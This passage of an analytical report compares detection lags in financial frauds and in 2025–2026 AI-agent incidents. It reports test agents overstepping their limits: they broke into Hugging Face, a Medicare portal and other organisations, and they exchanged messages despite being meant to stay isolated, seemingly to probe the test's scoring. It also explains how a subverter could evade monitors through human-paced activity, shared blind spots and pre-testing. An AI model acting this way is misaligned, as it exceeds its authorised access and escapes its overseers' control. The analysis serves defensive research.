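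How much Sarao contributed to the flash crash is disputed. The CFTC alleged that he ran the program for over two hours just before the sharp fall, putting nearly $200 million of downward pressure on the price. It said this contributed to an order imbalance, which in turn contributed to the conditions that led to the crash, a much weaker claim than that he caused it.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, studied detailed trading data and concluded that Navinder Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They blamed the state of the market and the way a large sell order was carried out, as regulators had in 2010. CME Group (2015), which runs the exchange, responded to the charges against Sarao by citing its earlier finding that the futures market hadn't caused the crash, though it had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

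The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance and creating artificial prices on several days, including the day of the crash. The court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. His admission is compatible with Aldrich and colleagues' conclusion. Sarao used the program on hundreds of other days without a comparable crash, which suggests it was at most a minor cause.

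The size of Sarao's contribution to the crash matters less here than the delay in detecting him. Regulators' staff spent months examining that afternoon's trading and did not attribute the crash to manipulation. Sarao was still trading E-mini futures in April 2015. A circuit breaker couldn't have stopped him, because he made his money from price changes far too small to trigger one.

### Recording every order

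In 2012, partly because the flash crash had been hard to reconstruct, the SEC ordered exchanges and brokers to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a shared database of orders and trades in US shares and options. Each firm records when it receives an order, passes it on, changes it, cancels it or carries it out. It sends these records to the database by 8 a.m. on the next trading day.

The system then checks the records and returns faulty ones for correction. It links the events that belong to each order, even if the order passes through several firms, and attaches a code for the customer, so an investigator can follow one trader who uses several brokers. Corrected data reach regulators five trading days after the event.

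The audit trail therefore mainly shortens the time it takes to explain what happened. It would not have helped stop Knight's losses, which were over long before the next morning. It also would not have recorded Sarao's E-mini orders, because it doesn't cover futures. Investigators would still have to combine separate sets of records to connect manipulation in one market with profits in another.

Cost has put the future of the consolidated audit trail (CAT) in doubt. *The CAT's Ninth Life*, by the law firm Katten, describes a rise in annual cost from an estimated $55.8 million to more than $248 million. An appeals court struck down the SEC's funding arrangements in July 2025, and the agency approved a two-year replacement in March 2026, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. Later that month the SEC approved cuts to processing and to how long the system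 must keep data, as XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) reports.

The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) opened a comprehensive review in April. In August the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said the agency would revamp the consolidated audit trail's funding, rescind the 2012 rule and consider whether it had the resources to take over (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*). Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reports that any change is likely to come in late 2027 or later.

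Keeping records for less time could matter most for slow schemes. An investigator who first suspects a trader after five years needs old records to find out when the conduct began and how the trader normally behaved. Investigators searching for Montes lost a clue in much the same way.

### Madoff and the warnings the SEC already had

A complete record of trades would also have helped little against Bernard Madoff unless somebody had compared it with what he told his clients. Madoff, a New York broker, claimed to invest their money in large companies' shares and use options to limit losses, but he was running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier clients with newer clients' deposits. He wasn't making the trades he reported, so there were no suspicious trades to flag.

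Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a rival investment firm, worked this out from published returns. He first complained to the SEC in 2000, and in 2005 sent it a long document arguing that Madoff was probably running the world's largest Ponzi scheme. He noted, among other things, that a fund invested with Madoff had lost money in only seven of 174 months. He also calculated that too few of the relevant options existed for Madoff's strategy to work at the size Madoff claimed.

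The returns were strong evidence against the fund. If a genuine version of the strategy lost money in just one month in five, and each month was independent, the fund should have had about 35 losing months. The chance of seven or fewer would be about one in a billion.

Such a calculation can show that an account of the returns is almost certainly wrong, but not what the truth is. Markopolos considered another explanation, that Madoff was illegally trading ahead of his brokerage customers' orders. Investigators could have distinguished the two explanations by asking the central depository for US shares whether Madoff held the shares on his clients' statements, which he did not.

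The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (August 2009) examined why nobody had made that check. It found that the SEC had received more than enough detailed information to justify a thorough inquiry. The agency had received six substantive complaints since 1992 and conducted three examinations and two investigations. Inexperienced staff had often accepted Madoff's own answers, even contradictory ones, and never properly verified his trades with an independent party. The report found no evidence that improper connections with Madoff or his family had influenced the staff who examined his firm.

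Madoff's scheme ended in December 2008, when clients hit by the financial crisis asked for more money than he had. He confessed to his sons, who told the authorities, more than eight years after Markopolos's first complaint. If that complaint gave good reason for suspicion, most of those years were part of the response lag. Unlike the Guptas, Madoff didn't need a hold over the investigators, who had the power to stop him but failed to use it.

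### What statistics could show about LIBOR

The manipulation of LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was harder to prove because no depository could settle the question. LIBOR was meant to measure what large banks paid to borrow from one another, and the interest on hundreds of trillions of dollars of contracts depended on it. Each working day, every bank on a panel submitted an estimate of its borrowing cost. In 2008 the dollar panel had 16 banks, and the dollar rate was the average of the middle eight estimates.

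Suppose the banks submit 3.01%, 3.02% and so on up to 3.16%. The middle eight estimates average 3.085%. If the bank that should submit 3.12% submits 3.00% instead, the middle eight change and their average falls to 3.075%. That hundredth of a percentage point is worth $250,000 on a three-month contract for $10 billion. A bank could therefore profit from a change that looked like ordinary daily variation.

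In May 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* published a statistical screen that compared each bank's submissions with the price of insurance against that bank's default. This insurance becomes more expensive when investors think the bank is riskier, so the bank's borrowing costs should rise too. Several banks' submissions had stayed suspiciously low.

The economist Rosa Abrantes-Metz and three colleagues soon tested the allegation with more screens, comparing LIBOR with other short-term interest rates and examining how individual banks' submissions varied. They found questionable patterns in the submissions, but concluded that the evidence didn't fit a material manipulation of the one-month dollar rate. In 2010 Connan Snider and Thomas Youle found that submissions bunched around the cutoff beyond which the calculation dropped them, as expected if banks were trying to move the average. They also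 found that the order of two banks' submissions could differ between currencies, though a bank's risk of default should be much the same in all of them.

None of this could prove that a particular submission was dishonest. Banks lent each other so little during the crisis that there was often no actual loan to compare with an estimate. A low submission could come from optimism, a wish to look healthy or a trader's request. Screens were better at detecting banks whose submissions stayed too low for months than small favours to traders, which might push the rate up one day and down the next.

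The proof came largely from what bankers had written and said. In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay more than $450 million to American and British authorities. Messages going back to 2005 showed its traders asking colleagues for submissions that suited their positions. The bank had also submitted low rates during the crisis to protect its reputation. One of its employees told an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in April 2008 that its submissions weren't honest, four years before the enforcement action.

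Even the messages didn't settle every case. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, a trader jailed in 2015, because the trial judge had misdirected the jury about what made a submission dishonest. If several rates were defensible, choosing the most profitable one was hard to tell from honest judgement. An official's choice between qualified bidders is hard to assess for a similar reason.

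The time each case took to notice, explain and stop varied enormously:

| Case | Time to notice | Time to explain | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Almost at once | Too long to help on the day | About 45 minutes |
| Flash crash | Minutes | Almost 5 months | A few minutes, by automatic pause |
| Sarao's spoofing | Not publicly clear | Almost 6 years from the design of his program to charges | The same |
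| Madoff | At least 8 years before the end | Until his confession | Within a day of his confession |
| LIBOR | About 3 years from the earliest messages to press reports | 4 more years to the Barclays settlement | The same |

In the two cases that ended within minutes, someone could stop the harm without first accusing anyone. The others continued because the activity looked like ordinary business and authorities had to establish the reason for it. More data helped only when someone had evidence of intent or an independent fact to check the data against.

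### Collusion without communication

Evidence of intent may be harder to find when AI systems make the decisions. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied this problem in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a 2025 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research. They simulated a market in which several trading algorithms each had some information about an asset's true value. The algorithms couldn't send messages to one another, and nobody told them to cooperate.

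Each algorithm learned by trial and error. It estimated the long-term profit from each possible trade in each situation and updated its estimates after every round. It usually chose the trade with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another. Competing traders who know that an asset is too cheap should buy heavily, which raises the price and reduces their profit. If they all buy less, the price stays low for longer and each can earn more. The algorithms learned to hold back in this way, and their profits stayed above the competitive level.

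Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two mechanisms. The first arose in markets where prices revealed enough about other traders' behaviour, and there the algorithms learned to punish aggressive trading. Suppose that each algorithm earns 10 a day while all hold back. If one trades aggressively, it earns 15 that day. The others then trade aggressively too, and everyone earns 6 a day for a while. Two days of this lose the first algorithm more than the 5 it gained, so it earns more by holding back. Human cartels rely on the same threat, but the algorithms learned to use it without any agreement.

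The other mechanism is a shared learning error and involves no punishment. In a market with many random trades, an aggressive trade sometimes loses a lot through bad luck. An algorithm may then avoid aggressive trading and never learn that it would have been profitable on average. If all the algorithms learn in the same way, they all become too cautious, which keeps profits high.

This is a serious problem for surveillance that looks for agreements. American law against price-fixing requires some form of agreement between competitors, and investigators often prove one with messages like those in the LIBOR cases. In the simulation there would be no messages to find, and nobody would have intended the result. Flagging unusual trades wouldn't help much either, because if every algorithm in the market holds back, that behavior becomes part of the baseline.

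A regulator with access to the algorithms could test them instead. It could put them in a simulated market, make one of them trade aggressively and see whether the others retaliate. That test would miss algorithms that had merely become too cautious, so the regulator would also have to compare their profits with those in a competitive market. That comparison is difficult when nobody knows exactly what profits competition would have produced.

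The results suggest that a subverter's AI agents might be able to coordinate by watching one another's effects on prices or decisions, without the messages that investigators have relied on. But the results come from a simplified market and a fairly basic learning method, so they don't show that real trading programs are colluding. Accidental collusion also isn't institutional subversion, because no hidden party is directing it.

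## How quickly were AI agents noticed in the incidents of 2025 and 2026?

By the end of 2026, AI agents had broken into enough organisations to compare directly how quickly they were detected, without using fraudsters and traders as stand-ins. One attack set off an alarm within 15 minutes. But the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to find out when their agents strayed into other organisations' systems. OpenAI took nine days in one case and at least six weeks in another.

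The table separates when somebody first noticed an incident from when the victim or the public heard about it. The two can be weeks apart, and news reports sometimes confuse them.

| Incident | Began | First noticed | Who noticed | Stopped | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, spies using Anthropic's AI | Unknown | Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic | Over about ten days | 13 November 2025 |
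| Breaches during Anthropic's own tests | April 2026 | Unknown | Anthropic | Unknown | 30 July 2026 |
| OpenAI agents in a Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown | To the US government, 10 September 2026 |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | 11 July 2026 | By 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face | Attack ended 13 July | 16 July 2026 |
| Attack on a company, described by Palo Alto Networks | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September 2026 |
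| DIVD, a Dutch security non-profit | Evening of 21 September 2026 | Alarm after 15 minutes, first action 19 hours later | DIVD | About 9 hours after the first action | About 24 September 2026 |
| Theft of cloud secrets, described by Microsoft | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 November 2026 |
| David Kennedy's unnamed client (unverified) | November 2026 | After about 4.5 hours | The client's staff | Attack ended after 14 minutes | 20 November 2026 |

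### Attacks from outside

The fullest account comes from the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), whose mostly volunteer staff find security flaws in software and warn the people at risk. WATTBA's *AI-agent kaapte binnen 1,3 seconde een beheerderssessie bij DIVD* (2026), an article on a Dutch technology site, summarises the forensic report that DIVD and the security company Merlon published on 25 November. An attacker used an AI agent to enter DIVD's helpdesk system on the evening of 21 September. DIVD's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the organisation did not act for 19 hours and needed another nine to close off all access. The attacker was inside for about 26 hours, slightly less than the sum of these intervals.

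The detection lag depends on when someone at DIVD first saw the alarm. If someone saw it that evening but didn't realise how serious it was, the detection lag was 15 minutes and the response lag was 28 hours. If nobody looked until the next day, the detection lag was about 19 hours. Clearer rules for responding to alarms would help in the first case, but the second requires someone on duty at night.

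Over those roughly 26 hours, the agent wrote 990 small programs, an average of one every 95 seconds. DIVD thinks a person would have written a few dozen at most. If the agent worked at an even pace, it wrote only about ten before the alarm. The attacker took the titles of about 41,000 helpdesk tickets and almost 49,000 email addresses, but couldn't go further because DIVD had divided its network into closed-off parts.

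The case also shows how easily reports can confuse the date of detection with the date of disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* gives 24 September as the day DIVD noticed suspicious activity. But the public case list from DIVD CSIRT, its incident response team, dates the case to 22 September, which fits an alarm on the evening of the 21st and a first response the following afternoon. Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026), published on 1 October, puts the public announcement a week earlier, so 24 September was probably the day DIVD announced the breach.

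David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency who founded the security company TrustedSec, told CNN on 20 November about an attack on an unnamed client. According to IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'*, he said that more than 30 types of AI agent probed the client's systems at once, and that the attackers got in, copied data and encrypted the file system in 14 minutes. Staff noticed about four and a half hours later, when the system produced errors and restarted. Kennedy is the only source for this account, and nobody has independently verified it.

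If Kennedy is right, the company took 19 times as long to notice the attack as the attackers took to carry it out. Noticing ten times sooner, after 27 minutes, would still have been too late. The agents' burst of probing might have given them away much earlier if someone had been watching, but Freedom Bunker's *Ex-NSA Hacker Says AI ‘Agent Swarm’ Gutted A Company In 14 Minutes* (2026) quotes Kennedy as saying that this client was "not one of the customers that we monitor 24-7".

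The attack that Microsoft described on 5 November was faster still. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* reports that an AI agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for exposed passwords and keys to extracting secrets from a cloud service. The article points out that a security team could meet a target of acknowledging every alert within five minutes and still start investigating after the data had gone. It also stresses that this single case can't show how fast such attacks usually are.

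### Agents that AI companies were running

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a group of spies that it believes the Chinese state sponsored. They used Anthropic's AI system, Claude, against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them. It disclosed the campaign publicly two months after first noticing the activity. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

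Anthropic could detect this campaign because the spies sent their instructions through its computers. Attackers can avoid this by using an open model, an AI system that anyone can download and run privately. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) linked the low cost of recent attacks partly to "cheap, capable open models". If a subverter used such a model, there might be no AI company able to notice.

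An AI company can also fail to notice what its own agents are doing. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, so it had noticed within five days of the start. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, later reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Despite this volume of activity, OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

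*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviews the early accounts of the breach from the companies involved and treats them as preliminary. Hugging Face used AI to help reconstruct thousands of actions, which it said took hours, but safety filters on commercial AI models blocked some of the analysis because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The agents' owner was not identified until 20 July. METR's report on why the agents had done it, published on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack, concluded that they seemed mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

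The Medicare case went unnoticed for longer. OpenAI agents accessed a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, between 44 and 74 days later, and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. OpenAI could stop its agents from August, but officials couldn't check the portal for damage until September unless they had noticed the access themselves.

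Anthropic's models entered the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests dating back to April 2026. Siddik explains that the instructions described the test environment, which another company supplied, as an offline simulation, although it was connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, after a review that followed the Hugging Face incident. It is not known when Anthropic first noticed them. If the earliest breach came to light only in that review, it had gone unnoticed for at least two and a half months.

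The delay may be partly because these were hacking tests, in which an agent that breaks into a computer appears to be doing its job. Neither the number nor the speed of its attacks is unusual for such a test, so a monitor would have had to check whether each target was part of the test.

Help Net Security mentions findings from Transluce, an AI research laboratory, that agents also probed for security weaknesses during ordinary data retrieval tasks. This probing should be easier to detect than a break-in during a hacking test, because an agent fetching data has no reason to look for ways into a system.

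### How long ordinary intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes the best-known yearly figure for how long intruders stay hidden. It measures "dwell time", the interval between the first evidence of a break-in and its detection, which is close to the detection lag. *M-Trends 2026* put the median at 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 days in 2024 but far below the 416 days recorded in 2011.

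Ransomware accounts for part of that improvement. Ransomware attackers encrypt a victim's files and demand money to restore them, so they have to reveal themselves, often within days of getting in. In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2024, the median time to detection was 5 days when the attackers alerted the victim, 10 days when the victim discovered the intrusion and 26 days when another outside party, such as the police, alerted the victim.

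The overall median time to discovery is too short a baseline for cases where a subverter wants to keep influencing an institution's decisions. Such a subverter has no reason to announce anything, but the median includes ransomware attacks, which the attackers announce. For example, if victims discover seven quiet intrusions after 5, 10, 20, 30, 60, 120 and 300 days, the median is 30 days. Adding four ransomware attacks that the attackers announce after 2, 3, 4 and 5 days lowers the median to 10 days, even though nobody has found any of the quiet intrusions sooner.

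Even the figures for quiet intrusions leave out undiscovered ones, just as Herbig's database leaves out undiscovered spies. They also cover only Mandiant's investigations, and organisations that hire outside investigators may not be typical.

Staff or monitors at DIVD, Hugging Face and Kennedy's client all noticed quickly compared with Mandiant's median of 14 days. This doesn't establish that victims detect AI agents sooner than human intruders. There are only three cases, and the unverified one was a ransomware attack, which the victim would have noticed anyway. OpenAI's delay in the Medicare case was at least three times the median.

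### What the speed figures measure

Security companies and government agencies have published several figures for the speed of AI agents. These figures measure different parts of an attack, and none measures how long detection took.

| Figure | What it measures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 seconds | From an administrator's login until the agent could act as that administrator | One step in the DIVD attack |
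| 5 minutes | From looking for exposed passwords and keys to extracting secrets | One case described by Microsoft |
| 14 minutes | From getting in to encrypting the files | Kennedy's unverified account |
| 35 minutes | Taking over one outdated server | A laboratory test |
| Under 3 hours | From choosing a target to gaining privileged access | An FBI warning |
| Under 10 hours | Working through a company's network | One case described by Palo Alto Networks |

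The laboratory test shows what these tools can do under favourable conditions. According to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026), the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, which is separate from the British agency, tested ARTEX, a freely available program for finding security weaknesses. The attacker also used ARTEX against DIVD. In the test, ARTEX took over the server in 35 minutes for about €2. A server with up-to-date software might have taken much longer to break into, or the attack might have failed. Kennedy's 14 minutes exclude preparation, since the attackers already had working usernames and passwords, which criminals often buy from other groups.

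Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' incident response team, described an attacker who left most of the work to AI agents and had them write an 80-page report on the victim's security. According to OODA Loop's *An AI assisted cyber attack inside a Unit 42 investigation*, the attack took less than ten hours, whereas several teams of human testers would normally need an estimated two weeks. Two weeks is 336 hours, so the agents were about 34 times as fast in elapsed time. If the human teams worked 80 hours in those two weeks, the agents were eight times as fast per hour worked, and the rest of the gap came from working through nights and weekends.

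The evidence that AI agents carried out the attack comes partly from the attacker, who claimed this while negotiating with the victim's side. Unit 42 also found signs of AI agents, including simultaneous requests to several leading AI models. Those requests are stronger evidence than the attacker's claim, because an attacker who wants to be paid may exaggerate their tools.

Palo Alto Networks' researchers warn that security teams will have to restructure to cope with the workload (Jones, 2026, *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*). They may well be right, but Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft and TrustedSec all sell protection against attacks of this kind, so each has a reason to publicise its fastest case rather than its median.

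These figures measure the time from entry to theft, so they also leave out failed attacks in which the agent never got in. Some prolonged attempts against universities in East Asia failed, according to a report by Amazon's security researchers cited in Eurasia Review. A fair measure of speed would follow every attempt from the start and count the failures, just as a fair measure of spying careers would count spies still active when the study ended.

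### Are AI agents easier to notice because they are noisy?

On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin's account of the statement, the AI tools work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively, learn from failure immediately and cost little to run on a large scale. The attacks exploited familiar weaknesses. The NCSC gave the example of a forgotten digital key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but can now be found by an agent in minutes.

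This matches the forecast in NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, that AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster, more efficient and able to work at greater scale. In December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in the most advanced AI models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

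But the NCSC also said in November that the current tools were noisy and therefore easy to detect. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* makes a similar point, citing reports by Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and the NCSC that describe agents scanning systems, testing passwords and adapting when blocked. Such attacks can leave "telltale bursts of activity". DIVD called the attack on its own systems "loud and very very messy". The agent had tried so many things at once that one part of the attack interfered with another.

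Some of this noise comes from persistence, because an agent exploring an unfamiliar network keeps asking for things it isn't allowed to have. Suppose a system refuses one request in 1,000 from honest accounts and one in five from the agent. Under the scoring rule from the payment office example, each refusal adds 5.3 to the agent's score and each permitted request subtracts 0.2, so *D*, the average evidence per act, is about 0.88. The alarm comes after about 16 requests, compared with 1,380 payments for the hostile agent in the payment office. That agent had permission to make all its payments, so no refusals raised its score.

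Real systems won't match these invented numbers, but the difference between them helps explain why an alarm could catch an intruder at DIVD within 15 minutes. It also suggests that alarms designed to catch intruders would be much less effective against a subverter who already has the necessary permissions. A burst alone is weak evidence in an office where legitimate AI agents produce bursts every day.

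Eurasia Review gives a hypothetical example of the same problem. A software vendor's account legitimately reads thousands of a customer's files overnight, then requests one drawing that belongs to someone else. A monitor that counts requests would not flag the extra one. A system that checks each request against the vendor's permissions could refuse it immediately, without determining whether the vendor had made a mistake or lost control of its account. But this kind of check needs a clear boundary, so it would not catch a biased choice between two qualified bidders.

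Dutch security agencies are less confident that AI will make attacks easier to detect. In a joint statement described in Blik op nieuws' *AI versnelt en vergroot de dreiging*, they said that attackers mainly use AI to automate and speed up their methods, and that attacks can become more advanced and go undetected for longer. The disagreement may be mostly about timing. The NCSC was describing tools it had seen in recent incidents, and it warned that future versions might be harder to detect if they prioritise stealth.

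Attackers could make some of these changes quite easily. A patient attacker could instruct an agent to act no more often than the staff do, rather than write 990 programs in 26 hours. The agent would then be much slower within each institution, but the attacker could run similar agents elsewhere at the same time.

Noise can also help people stop an attack once they have noticed it. DIVD said that the agent's overexplained comments made it easier to work out what its programs did. But there was still a 19-hour delay before the first response. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has since called for faster containment of such intrusions (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

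### How close are these cases to subversion?

The recorded incidents are a poor sample of what AI agents might do because conspicuous attacks are more likely to be included. People notice them sooner and have more to report about them. People also have to recognise that AI was involved. DIVD did so partly because the agent had left notes in its programs justifying its actions, which DIVD thought a human attacker wouldn't bother to write, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An attack by an agent that left no such notes could have been recorded as a person's work, and a less conspicuous attack might not have been recorded at all.

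All of these cases involved intrusions or agents that strayed from a test or task. As far as the published accounts show, none was a patient attempt to control an institution's decisions. An agent that steals email addresses finishes within hours or days, and encrypted files are hard to overlook. A subverter might instead want a benefits office to reject certain claims or a ministry to favour one supplier for years, which would be unlikely to come to light through an outage.

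The agents at OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to insiders because the companies were running them and had given them work. The companies were also among the slowest to notice their own agents, even though both employ people who study how AI agents misbehave. An ordinary office would usually have less expertise, and its AI assistant might be making only decisions it was allowed to make.

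## Does working in many institutions at once make a campaign easier to find?

A subverter who slows each AI agent to a human pace can make up for the lost speed by running agents in many institutions, but that also gives more people a chance to notice something.

Suppose each institution has a 1% chance of noticing the campaign in a given month. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* institutions notices it that month is 1 − 0.99^*n*.

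| Institutions | Chance that at least one notices in a month | Average wait for the first discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 months |
| 10 | 10% | 10.5 months |
| 100 | 63% | 1.6 months |
| 300 | 95% | 1.1 months |

By this estimate, a campaign that could hide in one institution for eight years would lose its first agent within about a month if it worked in 300. But the subverter would still have agents in the other 299. If each institution had to discover its agent on its own, about 266 of the 300 would still have noticed nothing after a year. Working in many institutions therefore exposes a campaign only if the institutions' chances of noticing are independent and one discovery leads to the others.

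### Shared blind spots

The institutions' chances of detecting the campaign are not independent if they all overlook the same thing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agents use a method no institution can detect, and that otherwise each institution has its usual 1% chance a month of detecting the campaign.

| Institutions | Monthly chance of discovery if independent | With a 20% chance of a shared blind spot |
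|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 300 | 95% | 76% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 80% |

The chance of no discovery never falls below 20%, however many institutions the subverter targets and however long the campaign lasts.

Reliance on one AI model could create such a blind spot. For example, 100 town councils might use the same model to recommend contractors and to review those recommendations. If the model can't recognise a certain kind of forged safety certificate, it will recommend the forger and then approve the choice in all 100 towns. Buying the review system from another company may not help, because that system may run on the same model. And if somebody has secretly trained the model to serve them, they control both the recommendations and the reviews.

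Using different models helps, but perhaps less than hoped. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three equally tempting wrong answers, independent models that both got it wrong would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. But the tests used exam questions, not attempts at subversion, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how likely models are to share a blind spot in a town council.

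The 20% figure also applies only if the subverter can't test methods in advance. A subverter who knows which model the councils use can often buy access to it and test methods on it first. If they try ten methods, each with an independent 20% chance of getting past the model, they have an 89% chance of finding at least one that works.

### Why adding monitors may not help

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) analyse shared blind spots mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, but their monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views.

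In their model, several monitors take readings of an AI agent's behaviour at intervals and combine them. Each reading contains some error. If the error has variance σ² and the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of *r*, the average of *N* readings has this variance:

variance = σ² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*)

Averaging over more monitors reduces their separate errors, but not the error they share. The delay before an alarm is roughly proportional to the variance of the average error. If the correlation between the monitors' errors, *r*, is 0.2, five monitors cut the delay to 36% of what it would be with one, and 100 monitors cut it to 21%, but no number of monitors can cut it below 20%. If the errors were independent, 100 monitors would cut it to 1%.

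Nagaraj and Lee describe this limit as "a floored rate, not undetectability". The alarm still comes, but later than you would expect from the number of monitors. Having the monitors check at different times doesn't remove the limit, because a fixed error that they all share affects every check.

Detection fails completely when none of the monitors records the thing that has changed. In one of the monograph's examples, every monitor counts a coding agent's destructive operations, but none records their targets. The agent can then switch from scratch files to the main version of the program without changing the count. Adding more counters would not reveal the switch, but a single monitor that recorded the targets could. In a benefits office, the equivalent would be monitors that count rejected claims without recording whose claims they are.

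A shared model also gives attackers a better return. Suppose finding a weakness in a model costs £1 million and exploiting it earns the attacker £10,000 per institution. The attack loses money if 50 institutions use the model, but makes a profit of £2 million if 300 do. Nagaraj and Lee similarly find that the worst losses across the system grow as more institutions adopt a model, provided the attacker's payoff grows with the number of institutions and the cost of the attack stays the same.

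Their most striking result concerns acts that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment or publishing a secret. If such acts occur at random at an average rate of Λ a year, the chance of at least one in *T* years is:

1 − e^(−Λ*T*)

At a rate of 0.02 a year, the chance over five years is 9.5%. Better monitoring can't reduce this chance, because the formula doesn't include monitoring. The only way to reduce it is to remove the agent's ability to perform the act.

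The result follows almost immediately from two assumptions, that the act takes no time and that monitoring doesn't affect how often it happens. The monograph's simulation can't test the second assumption, because it sets the time of each act without regard to the monitors. That assumption is doubtful for much subversion. Jia Tan spent 847 days preparing to insert the XZ Utils backdoor, and anyone who became suspicious in that time could have revoked the access it required.

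Nagaraj and Lee accept that a built-in delay changes the result. If a bank holds each large transfer for a day, its monitors have a day to stop it. Nagaraj and Lee class the delay as prevention rather than monitoring, but it helps only if someone checks the transfers while they are held.

Irreversible acts are more dangerous when a campaign works in many institutions at once. If agents in 300 institutions prepare quietly and then all act on the same afternoon, the first discovery comes too late to protect the other 299 institutions.

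The monograph's numbers are illustrative, and its statistical model reduces an agent's behaviour to two or three measures of risk. Nagaraj and Lee say that fitting the model to real systems remains an open problem. Their work is therefore useful for identifying how monitoring can fail, but not for estimating how often it will.

### North Korean remote workers

North Korea's placement of computer programmers in foreign companies is the campaign that best tests whether one discovery leads to others. The programmers work remotely under false or stolen identities, and most of their pay goes to the North Korean state. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* (March 2026) reports that these schemes brought in nearly $800 million in 2024. Fortune (2025) cites a United Nations estimate of $250 million to $600 million a year since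 2018, and reports that hundreds of the 500 largest American companies had hired such workers.

An American employer normally posts a new remote worker a laptop. If it went to China or North Korea, the employer would notice, so the workers pay people in the United States to keep the laptops at home and connect them to the internet. These homes are known as laptop farms. Court cases give an idea of how many employers a few helpers can serve:

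| People convicted | US employers affected | What the jobs had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 100 | Laptop farms, shell companies and their bank accounts |
| Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, in separate schemes | Almost 70 in total | Laptops at the two men's homes |
| Oleksandr Didenko | 40 | A supplier of stolen identities |

The counts for the Wangs come from the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (April 2026). The counts for the others come from CyberScoop's *American duo sentenced for hosting laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* and the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme That Generated Income*.

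The Wangs' scheme used the identities of at least 80 Americans and ran from about 2021 until October 2024. It continued for 29 months after American agencies published a warning about such workers in May 2022. The authorities knew about the campaign long before they knew where all of it was, like the investigators who knew in 1998 that Cuba had an agent somewhere in American intelligence.

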